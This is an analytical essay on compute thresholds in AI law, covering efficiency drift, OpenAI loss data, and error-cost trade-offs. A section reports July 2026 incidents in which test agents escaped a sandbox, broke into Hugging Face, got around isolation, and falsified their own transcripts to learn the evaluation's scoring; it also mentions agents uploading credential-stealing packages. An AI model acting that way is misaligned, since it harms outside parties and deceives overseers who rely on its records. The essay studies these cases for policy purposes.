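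The analysis so far treats danger as a fixed level of capability, which suits a law about weapons and cyberattacks. The EU's test instead compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the capability needed to meet it rises as methods improve. If everyone's methods improved equally, the improvements wouldn't make the threshold out of date, and it would matter only whether the leading companies still used more than 10^25 FLOP.

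### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI released the best data so far on recent pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text and proposes using them for shared safety standards.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. Log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the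 correct token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code against date and fitted two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

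A loss can fall because a developer found a better method or used more compute. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not FLOP, so we can't conclude from it that efficiency drift is now seven times as fast. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would make it possible to separate the two causes.

Even with the compute figures, one would need to know how much compute each loss used to take. Suppose that with the old methods

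loss = E + A/C^0.1

where C is compute. If E is 0.5, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken 95 times as much compute. If E is 0.3, it would have taken only 17 times as much. A new model that achieved this with ten times the compute of the old one would represent an efficiency gain of 9.5-fold in the first case and 1.7-fold in the second. The values of E and the exponent are invented, but they show how far the same two losses can mislead.

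The slow fall in loss before 2026 doesn't show that progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

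Ivanov tried to measure this effect across open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress seems to come from outside pre-training, and a drift estimate based on loss alone would miss it. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. Some of the progress made after pre-training also takes additional training compute, which the American laws count.

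The loss figures themselves have problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the published figures may not correct for this. A model that predicts longer tokens will have a different average loss even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. OpenAI also says that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

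A LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), offers a more ordinary explanation for the break. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then trained several larger models in a row, the loss would fall steeply for a while even if research had not sped up. This seems at least as likely as a sevenfold speedup in research. Some of the steep fall would then come from larger training runs, which a compute threshold does catch.

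Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis on December 5 to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model need not gain as much from long reasoning.

### Why small developers gain less

The equation behind the 2024 estimate assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found it largely wrong.

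"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. The researchers took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time back to an older version, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and together they made less than a tenfold difference. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain over older networks was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for innovations the researchers had not tested added less than another factor of ten, so at small scales they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

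Most of the rest came from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The other was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of data. By extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute, the two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

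Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and their reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, well below 22,000-fold. But the larger figure may be too high. They cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that it partly reflects larger training runs, which grew as methods improved, and that the true gain from better methods may be about ten times smaller. That would be 2,200-fold over 11 years, or about twofold a year.

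For small developers, the pace would be even slower. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the compute needed for a given capability takes more than five years to fall tenfold.

In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han found that the gains from data and model design were mostly independent. Multiplying the 12-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from model design gives a total of about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year, at 10^19 FLOP. Model design alone contributed only about 1.2-fold a year, which fits the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who left data out of their total because they considered the estimates for it too uncertain.

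Better data may help small developers most. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of each page matters more than it does for a large model, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Larger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this. A university that trains at 10^21 FLOP never had those problems, so it gains little from these designs.

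Scale also affects how one should read the figures that AI companies quote. Davidson describes how a company might calculate its yearly gain, using invented numbers:

1. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and new methods.
3. It works out that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold.

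If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson prefers this second calculation for studying what happens when a company cannot get more chips.

A regulator with a fixed threshold also needs to know how little compute the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model. This comparison is at a still smaller scale, so the gain is smaller. Extending the trend in Davidson's numbers gives about 2.1-fold. Company figures therefore probably exaggerate how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls below a threshold. The fall should also slow as the capability comes to need less compute, because new methods help less in smaller training runs.

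A company training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP gets nearly the full benefit of new methods, while a laboratory training at 10^22 FLOP gets much less. The models that the threshold misses will therefore cluster just below it. They would typically come from well-funded companies, which regulators can find more easily than hobbyists.

### Leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two simultaneous effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that all developers, including those with the most compute, can reach a higher level of capability with the compute they already have.

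Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower trains with 10^25, using the same methods. A sixfold improvement in those methods raises the effective compute of both, so the leader still has 100 times as much, but the follower is now closer to the leader's original level. If the follower's compute does not grow, it reaches that level after 2.6 years when methods improve sixfold a year, and after 4.2 years when they improve threefold. If its compute also quadruples every year, it gets there in 1.4 to 1.9 years. Gains that depend on scale would make all these delays longer.

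The delay between the leading companies is much shorter. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier.

The performance effect helps compute thresholds work, because a new dangerous capability will usually appear first in a model from one of the largest developers, and that model will probably be above the threshold. Heim and Koessler's first filter depends on this, although Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it does not always hold. The access effect makes a threshold less effective over time, because once the capability exists, more and more developers can reproduce it with training runs below the threshold. A threshold can therefore still cover many of the first models with a capability while missing most of the later ones.

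Pilz, Heim and Brown also count falling chip prices as part of efficiency. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both widen access by letting a company with a small budget build a stronger model, but they have opposite effects under a compute threshold. Cheaper chips let the company perform more operations, which may bring its model under the law, whereas a better algorithm lets it perform fewer. Forecasts based on training cost are little help in predicting which effect will dominate.

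The same paper lists several ways followers can also get a capability without training for it, including paid access to a model over the internet, the public release of a model's parameters and industrial espionage. Someone who downloads a strong open model or steals a closed one needs no pre-training compute. The figures of 1.5-fold or 1.9-fold a year for small developers leave out all these routes, so they are a poor guide to how soon a small group could have a dangerous model.

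### Is AI speeding up the research?

AI models now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. If this lets researchers find better methods sooner, the drift will accelerate, and the better models that result could accelerate it further. Davidson describes the condition for a runaway process with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

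If r is above 1, each round of improvement in AI researchers produces a larger one, even with the same number of chips. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI can speed up the search, and progress fades. Overestimating efficiency also leads to overestimating r. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before their compute has grown much. A legal threshold stays in place for years, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

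Some evidence suggests that AI makes individual researchers faster. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* page summarizes Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. But a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run experiments, so methods may not improve twice as fast.

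METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders cannot calculate a drift rate from the evidence that was published.

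Public measures of capability show faster progress, but the timing isn't clear evidence that AI-assisted research is the cause. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception is a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, which may be why it showed no acceleration.

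A second acceleration came in late 2025, this time at Anthropic, and many people attributed it to coding agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability trend sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company's trend sped up twice. The simplest reading is that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, one would expect OpenAI's trend to have accelerated again by now, since its researchers have coding agents too.

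Much of the curve in OpenAI's loss data can be explained by gw's account of a company catching up after two bad years. The data might look like that missing second acceleration because they concern pre-training, where reinforcement learning cannot be the direct cause. Faster research may well have contributed at both companies, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much.

If the faster drift comes from a company catching up, it should return to something like three- to sixfold a year once the delayed improvements run out. If it comes from AI help, it would continue and probably grow. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. If that raised the drift to tenfold a year, a threshold would be out of date by a factor of ten in less time than California took to get from signing its law to the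 first review of its definition.

The companies could settle much of this by publishing the compute behind each loss figure. Davidson also wants them to report how their newest methods perform with the previous year's compute. Such tests are smaller than a full training run and would show how much of the measured progress depends on scale.

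## How much is lost between capability and actual harm?

The damage an AI model does depends on its capability, who can use it, which tools and safeguards it has, and how well its targets defend themselves. A rule that measured capability perfectly would still miss some harm, and nobody has the data to say how much. The clearest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The main reason was probably the statute's narrow definition of an incident, though the compute threshold may also have been an obstacle.

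### What else determines the damage

A developer that offers a model only through its own service can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Tools matter because a model that only writes text can explain how to attack a server, but it needs software that runs its commands and an internet connection to carry out the attack. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output and keeping it off outside networks. The same model can have strong safeguards in one product and almost none in another. The target's defenses also matter, since an attack that relies on a known software flaw fails against anyone who has installed the fix.

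An example with invented numbers shows how these factors can outweigh capability. People try to misuse two models equally often:

| | Strong model, available only through its developer | Weaker model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 100% |
| Share of those that succeed | 20% | 2% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 200 |

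A rule that covers only the strong model ranks the two models correctly by capability, but it leaves out the weaker model, which causes 200 of the 220 attacks (91%). If the targets fix the flaws that the weaker model relies on and its success rate falls to 0.1%, it causes only 10 attacks, even though neither model has changed.

The capability tests in the example already measure both models correctly, so more accurate tests would not remove this error. Similarly, a perfect rain gauge would not have helped Angela, the farmer who had drought insurance but lost a maize crop to locusts and floods.

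The mismatch also produces false alarms, since a very capable model on an isolated computer does no damage as long as the isolation holds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it intended to be closed. The agents reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The agents also got around measures meant to isolate them from one another, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

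The agents ran on two models. The one mainly responsible was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

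Weaker agents could not have done this, but the same models would not have affected Hugging Face if they had been better isolated. OpenAI had also lowered the models' safeguards for the test, which is normal practice because evaluators want to know what a model can do without them. The EU's code of practice for frontier developers expects companies to report such results. So the evaluation, which is the main thing a compute threshold is supposed to trigger, also exposed an outside company to the models.

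Public access played little part in the attack, although most discussions of misuse focus on it. No customer asked for the attack, and the public could not use the model that caused most of the damage. A regulator who judged risk by the number of users would have ranked that model among the least risky.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This duty has two conditions. The incident must involve at least one frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 operations, and it must fit one of the statute's four categories. An analysis of the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out the categories, and the break-in fits the first three badly:

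| Category of incident | What else the statute requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's parameters without authorization | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known damage on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
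| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Only the fourth category requires no injury or damage. Some agents falsified their transcripts, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

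The break-in arguably posed a catastrophic risk under the statute, which lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both. But one could also argue that an attack on a single company, with limited damage, is far less serious than 50 deaths. The Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can make this judgment with confidence, and a company that is unsure has little reason to decide against itself.

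The state took the narrow view and said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. "Reporting threshold" most naturally refers to the definition of an incident, but it could also mean the compute threshold, which some people blame.

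One of them is Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said in the statement disclosing Claude's training compute that relying on a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish also says that California's November 2026 review of its AI safety laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, blames reliance on that threshold.

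This explanation works only if both of OpenAI's models were below the threshold, because a single frontier model meets the first condition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data do not settle whether the internal model was below it. McCandlish cannot settle it either, because Anthropic, according to the same statement, cannot see other developers' training data. State officials may have seen figures that the public has not.

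Even if California had set the compute threshold at zero, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fit one of the law's four categories, and by the state's reading it apparently did not. Broadening those categories would have been enough if either model was above 10^26, but if both were below, California would also have needed to lower the threshold.

The governor's office seems to have seen the definition as a problem. Executive Order N-9-26, which led to the review, called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like this one. That request would make little sense if compute were the only obstacle. The review follows "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework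 is getting even stronger* (2026). The review recommends wider incident reporting.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. But SB 53 already allows for incidents inside a company, because reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. The lack of an injury looks like a larger obstacle to coverage than the model's stage of development. By Constantin's account, OpenAI's proposal would also address that, because it covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

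Legislators added both limits to SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One change restricted certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, and another removed models below the compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now says that Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

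SB 53 gives the state one other way to learn about risks from unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the company decides which assessments to carry out, so it can report less by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

Whether this counts as basis risk depends on the law's purpose. If SB 53 is meant to insure against a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, it missed nothing in July, because no such catastrophe happened. If it is meant to detect when powerful models slip out of control, it missed one of the most important cases to date.

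### How Europe came to hear of it

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The European duty to report also depends on a definition, and the break-in doesn't clearly fit that one either, so the EU's lower compute threshold may not explain why OpenAI reported it.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents." These are incidents that lead to any of the following:

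- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property plausibly fits, and "property" seems to refer to physical objects, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, such as finished products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they later added rules for the underlying models.

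The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. Their examples include "(self-)exfiltration," in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. This suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, although OpenAI has signed a voluntary code with similar wording.

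The AI Act clearly applies only to models on the EU market. The internal model was never on that market, but GPT-5.6 Sol had been since at least July 9. An incident counts even if a model contributed to it only indirectly, so Sol's part in the attack probably brought the whole episode under the law. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report anything to the Commission.

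In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of software packages to the public registry for the programming language Ruby, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. It is unclear what counts as harm and which models count as being on the market, and a more accurate measure of the models' capability would not have resolved either question.

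### Harm from smaller and narrower models

The models in the Hugging Face case were among the most capable in the world, but other attackers use much less capable ones. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

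Many open models, like DeepSeek's R1, are probably below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The resold access, however, may well be to models that the laws already cover. In those cases the rule has classified the model correctly, and the harm comes from a failure to control who uses it. The British report is therefore good evidence that cheap models contribute to real attacks, but it does not show what share of the damage comes from models below a threshold.

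The centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. For this sort of crime, the target's defenses may therefore matter more than the attacker's model. Two countries with access to the same AI could suffer very different losses depending on how quickly their companies install updates.

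A model can be highly capable in one narrow field and useless elsewhere. Some biological models, for example, learn from gene or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help design medicines, and researchers worry that they could also help design a more dangerous pathogen. Because such a model does not have to learn languages, history and programming, it may need far less compute to become useful. President Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. By the usual formula, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion letters of genetic code would cross it, at 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

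That threshold disappeared with the order, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The statute applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. A model that handles only protein sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. So although SB 53 lists help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, it leaves out one kind of model that might give such help, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that.

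The evidence is weaker for biological models than for cyberattacks, which are already happening. The concern is mostly about what these models could make possible, and someone with a promising design would still need the skill and equipment to produce it.

Under SB 53, whether a risk counts as catastrophic also depends on what the model contributed. A risk is excluded if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source, or if the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. These exclusions make sense, because a law about AI should not treat a model as dangerous for repeating publicly available information. They also mean that anyone measuring the harm a threshold misses has to estimate what would have happened without the model, which cannot be determined from a capability test.

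### Whether a threshold should catch smaller harms

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that other laws cover most of these harms. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tools the attacker uses. Legislators aimed SB 53 at catastrophes, and Heim and Koessler propose thresholds for large-scale harm to society. By this reasoning, a threshold should not be blamed for missing credential theft, because it was not designed to prevent it.

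A compute threshold can miss most incidents but still cover most of the damage. Suppose 50 models are above the threshold, each with a 4% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and 5,000 are below it, each with a 0.1% chance. On average, the models above cause two incidents a year and the models below cause five, so the rule misses 71% of incidents. But if each incident costs $1 billion when the model is above the threshold and $10 million when it is below, the rule misses only about 2% of the damage. Someone who cares mainly about the worst cases could be satisfied with that.

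The share of the damage that the rule misses depends heavily on how bad the rare cases are. Nobody knows the real figures, but if one in a hundred of the incidents below the threshold cost $10 billion instead of $10 million, that share would rise to about 22%.

The other laws also have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI sees only a "colorable argument" for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, when a company's agents break into someone else's systems, because courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. OpenAI did not mean to attack Hugging Face, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to have criminal intent. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. So state law may offer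 a remedy even though SB 53 required no report. But a lawsuit usually begins after people know about the harm, and in this case they knew because OpenAI told them.

The purpose of SB 53 also makes the missed report harder to excuse. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter policies. It adds that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the state should hear about an escape that hurt nobody, because it reveals a weakness while doing little harm. Under a law that requires a report only after someone is injured, the state misses most of that evidence.

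The argument about other laws is therefore convincing for ordinary cybercrime with cheap models, where police and better security are probably more useful than a rule for developers. It is much less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage but involved loss of control and an unsupervised cyberattack, both of which the statute lists as routes to catastrophe.

Reports of such near misses would also help with measurement, since there are no AI catastrophes to count. The dozens of escapes the Governor of California mentions could be a start. But to estimate how often a given level of capability leads to harm, researchers would also need to know how many equally capable models ran under similar conditions without incident, and which tools and safeguards they had.

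## Where should the threshold sit when both kinds of error are costly?

A lower compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. The right level depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to cover a harmless one, which in turn depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. If the law requires only testing and reporting by large companies, 10^25 FLOP looks better than 10^26, mainly because those requirements are a fairly small burden on a company whose model is harmless. The case for the lower threshold is weaker if the law can delay a model's release. In the autumn of 2026 the choice became a public dispute between Anthropic, which wants a federal threshold of 10^25, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who thinks that threshold would draw in startups.

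### Weighing the two errors

Let a be the cost of a miss and b the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost = a × misses + b × false alarms

Suppose there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a regulator is choosing between two thresholds. The numbers are invented, and the last row shows what happens if the rule covers every model.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Misses | False alarms |
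|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| None, every model covered | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 cuts the miss rate from 60% to 10% and raises the false alarm share from 67% to 78%. These changes can't be compared directly because the two percentages have different denominators. In numbers of models, the lower threshold produces 5 fewer misses and 23 more false alarms, so it is better when 5a is greater than 23b, that is, when a miss is more than 4.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

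The same reasoning works for a single model. If the chance that it is dangerous is p, covering it is worthwhile when

p > b/(a + b)

Of the 28 models between the two lines, 5 (18%) are dangerous. When a is 4.6 times b, the right-hand side is also 18%, so the regulator is indifferent.

This can be combined with the earlier worked example. The best threshold, as a power of ten, is

c = d − e − σz

where d, e and σ are the danger level, the efficiency gain and the spread between models, as before, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share a/(a + b) below it. With d = 26 and e = 0:

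| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold if σ = 0.3 | Best threshold if σ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

When misses cost more than false alarms, a looser link between compute and capability is a reason to lower the threshold, though people usually cite it as an argument against having a threshold at all. Drift is also a reason to lower it, since a year of sixfold progress divides every figure in the table by six.

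Unlike the miss rate, the best threshold in this model doesn't depend on how many AI models there are of each size. This holds only if every false alarm does the same amount of harm. A regulator with 20 staff can probably read the reports on 40 AI models but not on 400, so beyond some point each additional false alarm takes attention away from a dangerous one.

The formula is more useful for deciding which way to move a threshold than for choosing one, because nobody knows d. If a dangerous model really takes 10^27 FLOP, every figure in the table is ten times too low.

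### A report or a licence

The loss from a miss in this formula is the harm that the legal duty would have prevented, which is usually much less than all the harm the model does. Under a weak duty, the losses from false alarms and misses are both small, so the ratio between them could be high or low.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. A duty to report costs the developer $50,000 and reduces the expected loss by a tenth. A licence that delays the release by two months costs $20 million and halves the expected loss.

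| Duty | Cost of a miss (a) | Cost of a false alarm (b) | a/b | Better threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $1 million | $50,000 | 20 | 10^25 |
| Licence | $5 million | $20 million | 0.25 | 10^26 |

If the possible damage is $100 billion instead, the ratios are 2,000 and 25, and the lower threshold is better for both duties. With these numbers, the lower threshold becomes better for the licence once the possible damage exceeds about $18 billion. Someone who expects AI catastrophes to be very large can therefore reasonably want a low threshold whatever the duty is, while anyone else needs to know the duty before choosing a threshold.

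The EU's rules roughly fit this pattern, since documentation duties begin at 10^23 FLOP and the heavier ones at 10^25.

There are few real figures for b. No developer seems to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53 or the EU's rules, and the proposals for a federal law don't include cost estimates. Anthropic describes SB 53 as formalizing practices that responsible labs already follow voluntarily. If so, the law costs those labs little, but a company without a safety team would have to build those practices from scratch.

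The federal proposal is more demanding. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would require covered companies to do the following, among other things:

- test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card, which documents testing and safeguards, for models that are materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones
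- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports
- protect the models against theft by outsiders and employees, with regular penetration tests

Security is probably the most expensive of these, because it has to cover the whole development environment and keep up with well-funded attackers.

Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and estimates that training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost somewhere around $10 million. If compliance cost $1 million, it would add a tenth to the cost of that run, but only 0.1% to the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. Fixed costs do weigh more on small developers, as Sacks argues, but whether a particular rule would cover those developers is a separate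 question.

Restricting a model is far more expensive. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, the White House used export control law in 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking the order. No compute threshold was involved, but the episode shows that a developer can lose all of a model's users because of an order aimed at only some of them.

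### How many models each line covers

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP contains only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Opus figure speculative, and Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models is about half as large. Only one model may therefore have been above California's threshold of 10^26.

The count at 10^25 is also uncertain. Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores when developers published too little to calculate it directly. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less. Some of the twelve have more reliable estimates, but others could easily belong below 10^25. Epoch AI also thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it.

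The disagreement is much larger for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the growth figure from Mertens and colleagues implies about 4 × 10^27, roughly 60 times as much. California's threshold would have covered the model only under the higher estimate, which exceeds the threshold by a wide margin.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for late 2026, so this section uses forecasts instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) has the most useful ones because it covers both thresholds. The table shows its central forecasts, with ranges in parentheses, beside Epoch AI's counts.

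| Threshold | Counted by mid-2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

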